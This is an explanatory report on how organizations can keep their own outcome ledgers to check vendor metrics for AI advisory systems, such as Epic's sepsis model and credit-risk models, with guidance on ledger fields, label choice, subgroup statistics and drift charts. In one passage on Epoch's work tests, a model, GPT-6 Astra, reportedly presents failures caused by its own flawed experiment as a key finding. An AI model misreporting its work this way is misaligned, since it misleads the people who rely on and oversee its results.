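# Outcome Records Kept by Organizations That Use AI Advice, as a Check on Vendor Metrics

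## What vendors report and what an organization's own records add

Hospitals, lenders and many other organizations use AI advisory systems when making decisions about people. An advisory system's output informs a decision that a person or the organization then makes. The organization that uses the system is the deployer, and the company that builds or sells it is the vendor. Deployers usually judge an advisory system by the vendor's performance figures. They can also keep their own record of how the system's advice turned out, but such a record can easily mislead, so the question is whether it is worth the effort of keeping.

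Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States, is a deployer. Its vendor, Epic Systems, holds about 41% of the American market for inpatient health-record software. Epic also offers a model that scores each adult patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 minutes. In ordinary use, a nurse or doctor sees a high score and decides whether to order tests or antibiotics. Whether the patient develops sepsis becomes clear over the following hours or days.

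Lending has the same parts. Suppose a credit union buys a model that estimates each applicant's chance of default. A loan officer reads the estimate and approves or declines the loan, and over the next year or two the credit union learns whether the borrowers it approved have repaid.

An outcome ledger is the deployer's own record linking each piece of advice to the decision taken and to what later happened. Each entry covers one case. A hospital's entry might record that the AI gave a patient a score of 41 at 2:15 p.m., a doctor ordered blood cultures at 3, and the patient had sepsis by the next morning. A credit union's entry might record that the AI estimated a 6% risk of default, an officer approved the loan, and the borrower missed three payments in the second year.

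American hospitals normally rely on vendors for AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals to a 2025 national survey and weighted them to represent the country. They found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI. Among those with predictive AI, which estimates risks, 74% had models from their health-record vendor and 68% had models from another company, with many using both. Another 55%, overlapping with these groups, reported self-developed models, though the researchers suspect that most of these are commercial models the hospital has adapted.

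### The measures in a vendor's report

Vendors describe performance with a few standard measures, which are easiest to follow as counts. For example, two hospitals might run the same sepsis model on 10,000 patients each. At Hospital A, a large referral center, 500 of the patients develop sepsis, compared with 100 at Hospital B, a small local hospital.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, flagged | 400 | 80 |
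| Sepsis, not flagged | 100 | 20 |
| No sepsis, flagged | 950 | 990 |
| No sepsis, not flagged | 8,550 | 8,910 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 7% |

Sensitivity is the share of events that the system flagged, which is 400 of 500 at Hospital A and 80 of 100 at Hospital B. Specificity is the share of cases without the event that the system did not flag, which is 90% at both. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases in which the event occurred, which is 400 of 1,350 (30%) at Hospital A and 80 of 1,070 (7%) at Hospital B.

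The model is equally good at both hospitals in the sense of sensitivity and specificity. Hospital B simply has fewer real cases to find and slightly more healthy patients to flag by mistake. If *p* is the share of patients who have the event, then

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)),

and with the other two terms fixed, PPV falls as *p* falls.

The effect is large in practice. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 patient encounters at Mass General Brigham. At an alert score of 9, the model caught 82.4% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 19.3% of the other encounters. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of encounters, so the PPV was 11.4%, or roughly nine patients to check for each real case. The sepsis rate was 3.9% at the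 group's academic hospitals and 0.9% at its smallest rural ones. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the formula would give a PPV of about 15% at the academic hospitals and just under 4% at the small ones. These figures are only a rough guide, because sensitivity and specificity would probably differ between sites too. A small hospital that plans its staffing around a PPV from large teaching hospitals can expect several times as many false alarms per real case as it planned for.

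Unlike these measures, AUROC does not depend on the threshold, the score above which the system raises a flag. It is the probability that the system scores a random case with the event above a random case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers like it because they can compare sites that use different thresholds. But AUROC does not show how many alerts staff will face. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, which pooled AUROCs from 22 outside studies of Epic's models.

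AUROC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the event. If a vendor halved every risk its model produced, the AUROC would stay the same, because the order of the patients would not change. A lender that sets interest rates from predicted default risk would quickly notice if those risks were halved. Anyone at Mass General Brigham who read a sepsis score of 60 as a 60% risk would have badly overestimated the danger, because the PPV did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

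### How a vendor arrives at its figure

Behind a single number such as "AUROC 0.83" lie several choices, and the vendor makes most of them.

Epic develops its models on records from a small number of hospitals. According to Patel and colleagues, its published range for the first sepsis model, 0.76 to 0.83, came from three sites. Its figure of 0.73 for predicting unplanned readmission came from one site. For a model that predicts missed appointments, Epic gave 0.77 without a margin of error. Outside studies then found results below Epic's ranges for the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models, but the pooled figure for its deterioration index, 0.79, nearly matched Epic's 0.80.

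A vendor's figure can also be lower than what others measure. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88 for the second sepsis model at the three health systems where it was developed. Dutta and colleagues measured 0.89, probably because Mass General Brigham had trained this version on about 250,000 of its own encounters, whereas the first version used the same fixed formula everywhere. Even with local training, performance varies by site. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 for the second version across four health systems.

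A vendor's metrics also depend on the outcome label, the rule for deciding whether the predicted event counts as having happened. No single test determines whether a patient has sepsis, and several official definitions are in use. Epic trained the second version on one called Sepsis-3, which is common in research. Dutta's team scored the same predictions for the same patients against three definitions, so only the label differed. Under Sepsis-3 there were 5,832 cases and the AUROC was 0.89. Under a definition based on the rules for federal hospital quality reporting, there were 2,366 cases and the AUROC was 0.94. Under the definition that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for public health surveillance, there were 3,881 cases and the AUROC was 0.85. A credit vendor can make similar choices about its label. It can count a loan as bad after 30 days without payment or after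 90, and can track the loan for one year or for three.

Exclusions matter at least as much but attract less attention. About two-thirds of the encounters in the Mass General Brigham data were emergency visits that ended without admission. Very few of those patients had sepsis, and a model can easily rank most of them below someone who is seriously ill. The AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.89 with these visits included and 0.75 among patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department. Both numbers are correct, but the second is much more relevant to a hospital that wants alerts for its wards. The unit of counting also affects the AUROC, though less. The 0.89 comes from counting each hospital visit as one case and using the highest score before sepsis began. When the researchers instead checked whether each prediction was followed by sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.84.

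The threshold is the setting that deployers most often choose themselves. Epic offers general guidance, and each hospital sets its own threshold. The same threshold can perform very differently in different patient populations. Patel and colleagues' review of Epic's end-of-life model includes two studies that used a threshold of 45. The model had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 70% among patients with metastatic cancer, but a sensitivity of 23% and a specificity of 98% among people aged 65 or older in the southeastern United States. A vendor's sensitivity figure is therefore close to meaningless without the threshold and population behind it.

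Epic describes its development methods and results in model briefs for customers, so a hospital can normally find a model's stated purpose, number of development sites, training label and headline AUROC. People without institutional access cannot read the briefs. Stanford HAI's *Flying in the Dark* (2021) describes a study in which researchers compared the documentation for 12 Epic models with 15 sets of expert guidelines. At that time, the documentation for most of the models covered the basics of purpose, training data and statistical method. Only a third of the models had been tested outside the setting where Epic trained them. Most of the documents had nothing on tests for racial, ethnic or sex bias, few covered change over time, and almost none compared the benefit of early warnings with the harm of false alarms.

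Better documents would close some of these gaps, but they would not let a hospital recalculate the vendor's figure under another label or for its own mix of patients. That requires the individual cases, and those behind the vendor's figure belong to other hospitals, though the hospital does have its own cases.

### Language models

A language model that drafts clinical notes or research summaries often has no single event to predict, so there is no sensitivity or AUROC to report. The usual substitute is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a common scoring rule. Bielick, Awwad and colleagues argue in *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) that benchmark scores cannot replace evaluation where the model is used, and note that only 5% of 519 studies of language models in health care used real patient data.

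Some of the clearest recent evidence comes from outside medicine. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has been giving leading models tasks from its own staff's work and grading the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines a model's score as the share of those standards its output meets, and explains that a colleague would have to reject or revise any work scoring below 100%. The October round had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong and colleagues report an average of 65% for the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that allowed the models under study too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

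*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six met the employee standard. A buyer who saw only the index would have known which models ranked highest, but not that a colleague would still need to check and correct their work on tasks like Epoch's.

The tasks come from a single research group, and the models might do better or worse on another organization's work. Epoch's exercise is also a test on local work rather than an outcome ledger, because Epoch chose the tasks for the test and only graded the output. A ledger would cover the requests that staff actually made and record whether they used each draft and whether anyone found errors after publication.

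### Event logs and outcome ledgers

Many deployers already keep a more limited record called an event log, an automatic technical record of a system's inputs, outputs and errors. Software writes each entry when the system is used, before the outcome exists. An engineer can learn from a sepsis model's event log how often the model ran, how many alerts it sent and whether a feed of laboratory results failed overnight. Nobody can calculate sensitivity or PPV from the log, because both require knowing which patients developed sepsis.

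The two kinds of record can share a format. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes MedLog, a protocol modeled on syslog, the standard for recording computer system events. Each use of a medical AI model creates a record with nine fields: header, model, user, target, inputs, artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. The researchers applied MedLog to four systems in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam. They found that a model for predicting patient attendance performed worse during severe weather, and that laboratory testing rose after alerts about deteriorating patients in intensive care. Both findings required information about what happened after the model ran. A hospital that leaves the outcomes field empty has only an event log, even if the other eight fields are detailed.

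A complete ledger also needs a record of how people responded to the advice. During its evaluation, Mass General Brigham stored the sepsis scores but hid them from clinicians, and the researchers later matched the scores to patients' records. That gave them the advice and the outcome for every encounter, which is all that the measures in the table above require. Hiding the scores also prevented clinicians from acting on them and changing the outcomes. But it left no responses to record, so the hospital cannot tell from the data whether its doctors would have acted on an alert, or whether acting would have helped the patient.

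## What each entry has to record

The missing responses at Mass General Brigham are one example of a gap in a record. Other gaps cause similar problems, and a deployer often notices one only when it needs the missing field to answer a question.

The table shows two complete entries, both invented. In the first, hospital staff act on a sepsis alert. In the second, a loan officer overrides a credit model.

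| Field | Sepsis alert | Loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | Patient 20817, third hospital stay | Application 55102 |
| Time of advice | March 4, 2026, 2:15 a.m. | June 10, 2024, 11:05 a.m. |
| System version | Sepsis model 2, retrained January 2026; alerts at 9 or above | Credit model 4.1; advises declining above 8% |
| Inputs at that moment | Temperature 38.4 °C, heart rate 112, white cell count from the previous evening, no lactate result yet | Income $52,000, debts 31% of income, credit file from 10:58 a.m. |
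| Advice and score | Score 14, alert | 11% risk of default, decline |
| Seen by | Ward nurse, 2:21 a.m. | Loan officer, 11:20 a.m. |
| Judgment beforehand | Nurse's concern about infection "low" at 1:50 a.m. | Officer's view "approve" at 11:15 a.m. |
| Final decision | Doctor ordered blood cultures and antibiotics, 2:50 a.m. | Officer approved $9,000 over 36 months, June 11 |
| Reason for override | None; staff followed the advice | Low income last year reflects parental leave, now over; employer's letter on file |
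| Outcome | Met the Sepsis-3 definition; did not meet the surveillance definition | Never 90 days late within 24 months |
| Date of outcome | March 4, 2026, 7:30 a.m. | June 11, 2026 |
| Strata | North campus, surgical ward, woman, aged 71, self-reported ethnicity | Eastside branch, first-time borrower, aged 30–39 |

### The case and the advice

The case identifier links the advice to what happens afterwards. Epic offers hospitals a free monitoring tool called seismometer, and Epic's *Getting Started* guide describes the two tables it needs. One has a row for every prediction, with its time, score and inputs. The other has a row for every later event, such as a treatment or a diagnosis. In the guide's example, a patient's score rises from 0.5 at 8:00 to 0.99 at 8:15, and the patient meets one definition of sepsis at 10:36 and another at 10:45. Without an identifier that appears in both tables,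 a hospital cannot match scores to diagnoses, so it cannot calculate even the PPV.

The time of the advice shows whether it came early enough to be useful. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 0.87 using every score up to discharge, 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, using only scores from before a doctor first ordered a test or treatment that suggested sepsis. Doctors had ordered fewer tests by that point, so the model also had less data. Calculating these figures requires the time of each score. The model produced a score every 20 minutes, or about 270 over the median stay of 91 hours. A hospital that stored only each patient's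 highest score could not repeat this analysis.

The inputs help explain a result like that. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* quotes a news release in which Jenna Wiens, the corresponding author of the Michigan research, said she suspected that some of the model's data encodes doctors' own suspicion of sepsis. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's that other organizations had studied the model in different workflows and published on its benefits for patients. A hospital that stores the inputs can investigate for itself, for instance by counting the high scores that came after someone had ordered a blood culture. It needs to store the values as they stood at the time, because laboratories correct results and applicants correct their stated income, and inputs rebuilt a year later may include information that the system never had.

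Each entry has to record the system version, because without it a deployer cannot tell drift from an update. If PPV falls in April, the patients may have changed, or the vendor may have installed a new model in March. The same field should include the threshold, because a hospital that lowers it will get more alerts from the same model. Updates can be frequent. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that workshop participants named the pace of vendors' releases as a barrier to monitoring.

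Each entry also needs separate fields for the advice and the score. A hospital that records only "alert" or "no alert" can count false alarms at its current threshold, but it needs the score to work out how many it would have had at another threshold. A lender needs the estimated risk itself to check calibration.

### The person's response

Each entry needs to show whether anyone saw the advice. Otherwise, an alert that a nurse read and dismissed looks the same as one that never reached a screen, though the dismissed alert might call for a higher threshold and the undelivered one for a software repair. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American nonprofit, brought health-system leaders together to compare their practices. Its *AI Monitoring* treats user adoption, statistical performance and patient outcomes as separate things to monitor, because an accurate model has no effect if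 clinicians ignore it.

Deployers probably leave out the person's judgment before seeing the advice more often than any other field. It is the only field that directly shows whether the advice changed the person's mind. In the loan example, the officer had already decided to approve, saw advice to decline, and did not change the decision. If the ledger had recorded only the final decision, nobody could have distinguished this officer from one who was undecided and looked for reasons to disagree with the model.

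Collecting the judgment takes time that staff don't have during an emergency. A hospital could ask for it in a random sample of cases or take it from a rating that nurses already enter on their rounds. It could also infer the judgment from orders, as Kamran and colleagues did when they treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as a sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. Among the stays with sepsis, 85% had such an order before the patient met the formal criteria. This is a rough substitute because doctors also order these things for other reasons.

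Each entry has to record the time of the final decision separately, with enough detail to show what staff did. "Alert acknowledged" does not show whether the patient received antibiotics. When staff override the advice, a short recorded reason lets the deployer group overrides by cause. Some will be based on facts the model lacked, such as the parental leave in the example, and others on a general distrust of the system. A lender that sees many of the first kind could ask its vendor to add an input. A fixed list of reasons makes overrides easy to count, but it needs a line for free text, or staff whose reason isn't listed will pick the closest option.

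### The outcome, its date and the group

A ledger, unlike an event log, records the outcome. The outcome's date matters for two reasons. First, it shows whether the lender has watched a loan for long enough. If the label covers 24 months, "no default" means little after six. Second, the date determines how early a warning appears to be. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. By that standard, an alert two hours before the patient meets the definition is about five hours late. Eight cases are few, and experts disagree about how to define sepsis, but a hospital can examine the question only if it has both times.

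Strata are the subgroups to be analyzed separately, such as those defined by site, age, sex or ethnicity. Deployers often have to get this information from outside the AI system, because vendors may deliberately leave race or sex out of the inputs. Privacy and lending laws limit which groups a deployer may record. Without strata, a deployer can measure how well the system works on average but can't tell which groups it works poorly for.

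### Cases with no alert, and advice that nobody used

The records need to include cases the system did not flag. If Hospital A in the earlier table opened entries only for flagged patients, it would have 1,350 entries, enough to calculate a PPV of 30%. The 100 patients with sepsis whom the model missed would not appear, so the hospital could not calculate sensitivity. If the model missed 300 more, the records would not show those misses either. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an outside test of the first Epic sepsis model, which was already in routine use, found a sensitivity of 33% across 38,455 hospital stays. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and have no way to notice the cases that never produce one.

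Storing a score for every patient takes little work, but finding out what happened may take more if someone has to read the chart. In that case, the hospital can check a sample. If Hospital A checks all its flagged stays and a random tenth (865) of its 8,650 unflagged ones, it should find about 10 of the 100 missed cases, and multiplying by ten gives an estimate of the total. The estimate is imprecise because a count of 10 is compatible with anything from about 50 to 180 missed cases, which puts sensitivity between 69% and 89%.

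The ledger should also include advice that staff ignored, because doctors tend to act on the alerts that look most convincing. If Hospital A's doctors acted on 600 alerts, including 350 of the 400 real ones, a record of only those 600 would show a PPV of 58%, almost twice the true value. Likewise, a lender has to enter the applications it declined, and it should mark their outcomes as unknown because someone could later read a blank as "no default".

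Organizations should also record AI advice that is hidden from staff. Hospitals sometimes run a system in a silent trial, which *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines as testing in the intended setting without affecting care. In one British example, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists could not see the AI's output, and the evaluators reviewed it afterwards to choose settings and prepare safety documents. Entries from a silent trial record what staff decide without the AI, which gives the hospital a baseline for the months after launch. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that practice varies widely, so a hospital will have to choose the fields for itself. The international project CANAIRI is working on guidance, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for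 global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

### Keeping the record independent

A deployer can fill in every field and still end up with a record that makes the system look better than it is, most easily by choosing the outcome label after seeing the results. Dutta's team found that the AUROC depends on the definition of sepsis, so a manager who wanted a good number could pick the definition that gave the highest one. The deployer can prevent this by writing a dated document, before the first entry, that names the event, the data source, the follow-up period and the person who settles unclear cases. If the deployer later finds a better label, it can add a second dated version and report results under both.

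Staff should also complete the advice, judgment and decision fields before anyone knows the outcome. A loan officer who explains an override after the borrower has defaulted will remember the case differently from one who wrote down the reason that day. Staff should add the outcome later, separately and with its own date.

An append-only record lets people add rows but not change or delete them. If a laboratory corrects a result, it adds a new row that points to the original and gives the reason. Software can make tampering visible by storing a short code with each row, calculated from that row and the previous row's code. If someone alters an old row, the stored codes from that row onward will no longer match the recalculated ones. Someone with full control of the system could replace all the codes, so an outsider, such as an auditor, should hold copies of them.

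The vendor should not be able to edit the ledger, though its software may write the advice into it. A hospital can keep this independence without building its own tools. Epic's seismometer, for example, works on the hospital's own data, and anyone can read its code. Axios' *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models* (2024) reported Epic's statement that the tool automates the slowest part of validation, collecting and mapping the data. Hospitals should read the tool's configuration file, which sets the outcomes and patient groups for analysis, because accepting it unread lets the vendor choose the outcome used to judge its model. Epic's guide says that the model's developer should provide much of the file's detail and that the hospital can modify it.

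### Choosing the outcome label

A label fixed in advance can still be a bad one. The best-known example is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for care management, a program that gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the program, and referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enroll them.

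The vendor had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's health-care costs in the following year, without using race as an input. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients' costs were $5,147 and White patients' were $4,995. An organization that recorded cost as the only outcome would have found little wrong.

The researchers then linked the same scores to diagnoses and laboratory results. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia at a given score. These differences arose because the model's label was cost. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, so a model that predicted cost correctly would rank them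 as less needy than equally sick White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the gap in spending to barriers to care, such as transport and work, and to the way the health system treats Black patients.

A simulation of the effect on enrollment replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. The share of Black patients in the automatic group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was meant to predict.

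A second experiment is closer to what a vendor could do. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the label from one to the next, and tested them on the rest. The table shows the characteristics of the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
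|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three are fairly similar by the usual measures of accuracy, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last. Each choice is defensible. Cost was reasonable for a program meant partly to save money, and it was the industry's standard measure. A count of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of need because it depends on diagnoses, and people who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses. A more basic problem is that the sickest patients may not be the ones the program helps most.

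The doctors' decisions did little to correct the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random enrollment at the same scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9%. The data contained no reasons for the doctors' choices, so the researchers could not separate medical judgment from administrative obstacles.

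After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Later researchers have used the case to test other methods. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs, as well as the label, affects which patients a model selects. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses a method called AEquity to compare the same three labels, and reports that a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased one, which is encouraging for smaller deployers that will never have millions of entries.

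Each entry should have one fixed main label but store several outcomes, as the sepsis entry does with its two definitions. A lender could record missed payments, final losses and any extensions staff granted. If loan officers give some borrowers extra time more readily than others, "90 days late" partly measures the officers' leniency.

### Free-text advice

When a language model drafts a discharge summary or a letter to a borrower, the advice field has to hold the full text. Rao and colleagues point out that an AI system can respond differently to the same input, so running a saved request again may not reproduce the draft. The entry also needs the prompt, including any standing instructions that the deployer or vendor adds to the user's request, and the settings, such as the one that controls how much the wording varies. If the system looks up documents before answering, the ledger should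 keep copies of the passages it retrieved. If a summary gives the wrong dose of a drug, for example, a pharmacist can check the retrieved medication list to see whether the list was wrong or the model misreported it. The version that the staff member signed belongs under the decision, since the changes show what that person corrected.

If a vendor does not disclose its standing instructions or the exact model behind its product, the deployer can record the product name and time, and run a fixed set of test requests every week to catch unannounced changes. A complete record can also contain a great deal of personal information, which creates a privacy risk.

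The outcome is harder to record, because there may be no later event to wait for. IHI suggests structured review by clinicians for accuracy, completeness, tone and safety, but acknowledges that best practices are still developing. One workable design starts with a random sample of all drafts, because a sample of only those that drew complaints would miss errors nobody noticed. Graders receive each draft with the patient's chart and a written scoring guide, but without any sign of whether a person, the current model or an earlier version wrote it. Including documents written by staff provides a comparison, and hiding the source helps keep graders' opinions of AI from affecting the scores. Graders may still recognize a model's style, so the organization can ask them to guess the source and check how often they are right. Two people should grade some of the same drafts independently, to show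 how much the scores depend on the grader.

If graders find serious errors in 10 of 200 randomly chosen drafts, the estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%. A sample of that size has an 82% chance of missing an error that occurs once in a thousand drafts, so staff also need a way to report mistakes as they find them. The deployer should count those reports separately, because adding them to the sample would inflate the estimated rate.

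Another language model could grade every draft, which people could not do at scale. In workshops described by Rao and colleagues, participants asked how such automated grading should fit with human review. A deployer can at least have the grading model grade drafts that people have already scored, and count the serious errors it misses.

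## Breaking results down by group and over time

An overall figure calculated from a deployer's ledger can hide a group for which the system barely works. Hospital A's model flagged 400 of 500 sepsis patients, a sensitivity of 80%. Suppose 50 of the 500 were on dialysis. If the model flagged 20 of those 50 (40%) and 380 of the other 450 (84%), overall sensitivity would still be 80%. If it missed all 50 dialysis patients and still flagged 380 of the others, overall sensitivity would fall only to 76%.

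Small groups are also the hardest to measure. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, trained a model on 217,672 mammograms from Emory University. The model had an AUROC of 0.945 and a sensitivity of 68% overall, but performed notably worse in some subgroups. Only 19 of the 7,346 positive images came from American Indian or Alaska Native patients. If the model had found 13 of those 19, its sensitivity for the group would also be 68%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 46% to 85%. Some of the 19 images may show the same patient, which would widen the range further.

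### How much a small count can show

Suppose a sepsis model has a PPV of 20% across a hospital, and 12 of the last 100 alerts on one ward were real. The ward's PPV is 12%, but another 100 alerts would probably have given a different number. A 95% confidence interval shows which underlying rates are reasonably compatible with the count. For small counts, the Wilson interval is a good choice. If *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of alerts and *z* is 1.96, its two ends are

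(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 12 real alerts in 100, the interval is about 7% to 19.8%, so the data only just suggest that the ward's PPV is below the hospital's. For 6 in 50, which is also 12%, the interval is about 6% to 24%, so the ward may be no different from the rest of the hospital.

The sample size for PPV is the number of alerts, and for sensitivity it is the number of real events. A ward with 2,000 patients and 10 sepsis cases therefore has only 10 cases from which to estimate sensitivity. A deployer can calculate in advance how large a difference it could detect with its counts. With 50 alerts, it has only about a one-in-four chance of getting a statistically significant result when the true PPV is 12% rather than 20%. It would need about 175 alerts to raise that chance to 80%.

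Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested a fairness audit on synthetic patients, so they knew which disparities existed. Whether a gap reached significance correlated more strongly with its size relative to the smallest gap the audit could detect in that group (a rank correlation of 0.78) than with its raw size (0.56). They point out that a finding of no disparity looks the same whether none exists, the group is too small, or the audit examined the wrong features. A report of "no difference" for a ward should therefore give the smallest difference the audit could have detected.

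A low PPV in one group may also occur because the event is rarer there, so the hospital should compare sensitivity and calibration across groups before concluding that the model works worse for that group. For sepsis alerts, Roy and colleagues would prioritize missed cases, because delayed treatment can kill.

### Testing many groups

If a hospital tests 20 patient groups at the 5% level and the model works equally well in all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, provided the tests are independent. The chance is usually somewhat lower because groups overlap. A patient can be both over 70 and on the north campus, for example. Repeating the tests every month for a year produces an average of 12 false alarms in 240 tests.

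The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 strata is flagged only if its p-value is at most 0.25%. The ward with 12 real alerts in 100 would not be flagged under this strict rule. Its p-value is 4.6%, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 4.6% of the time. Roy and colleagues use a milder method, the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.25%, the next with 0.5%, and so on up to 5%. It then finds the last p-value at or below its threshold and flags that group and every group ranked before it. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, rather than the chance of having any false alarms.

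Running fewer tests also helps. A hospital that chooses five groups before seeing the results, each with a reason to expect trouble, has about a 23% chance of a false alarm. It can still look at other groups, but should treat a surprising result as tentative until it checks the next quarter's data.

Partial pooling moves each group's estimate toward the overall rate, and moves small groups the furthest. A simple version adds the same number of imaginary alerts to every group. Suppose the hospital adds 50 and counts 10 of them as real. A group with 6 real alerts in 50 then goes from 12% to 16% (16 in 100), while a group with 120 in 1,000 goes from 12% to 12.4% (130 in 1,050). Statistical software can choose how many alerts to add based on how much the groups differ beyond chance. Extreme results in small groups are often due to luck, so pooling usually makes the estimates more accurate. But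 it also makes a small group with a real problem look closer to average, so the raw counts should appear beside the pooled estimates, unless privacy rules require the hospital to hide very small counts.

A longer window includes more cases but delays the result. A ward with 10 alerts a month needs about a year and a half to reach 175. If its PPV fell from 20% to 12% halfway through, the PPV for the whole window would be about 16%, too low for the first half and too high for the second.

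### Control charts and CUSUM

Drift is a change over time in the cases, or in how inputs relate to outcomes, that alters a system's performance. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* that hospitals watch for drift with control charts, a tool they already use in other quality work. A control chart plots a figure over time, with limits that mark its normal range. The figure should rarely cross those limits through ordinary variation, but it should cross them quickly after an unexpected change, such as a new treatment guideline that alters patients' outcomes.

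Suppose a hospital has 100 alerts a month and a stable PPV of 20%. Chance alone gives the monthly figure a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The simplest chart sets limits three standard deviations from the average, at 8% and 32%. If the true PPV fell to 15%, the monthly figure would drop below 8% only about once in 80 months. A hospital using this chart would notice a collapse in PPV but could miss a modest, lasting decline like this one for years.

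The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is better at finding such declines because it adds up small shortfalls. The hospital first takes a target from a stable period, here 20%. It then chooses an allowance, a shortfall small enough to ignore. Each month, it subtracts the observed PPV and the allowance from the target, adds the result to a running total, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. In symbols,

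*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + target − *x*ᵢ − *k*),

where *x*ᵢ is the month's PPV and *k* is the allowance. The chart raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives half a standard deviation as a common allowance and four standard deviations as a common threshold, which here are 2 and 16 points.

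| Month | PPV | Shortfall minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 15% | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 14% | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 16% | 2 | 9 |
| 6 | 13% | 5 | 14 |
| 7 | 15% | 3 | 17 (alarm) |

No month came near the simple chart's 8% limit, but the CUSUM chart raised an alarm in the fifth month of the decline. A lower threshold would trigger the alarm sooner but also produce more false alarms. For this hospital, a standard approximation gives the following averages.

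| Threshold | Time to a false alarm if nothing has changed | Time to detect a fall to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 10 years | 4.7 months |
| 16 points | 28 years | 6.0 months |
| 20 points | 78 years | 7.3 months |

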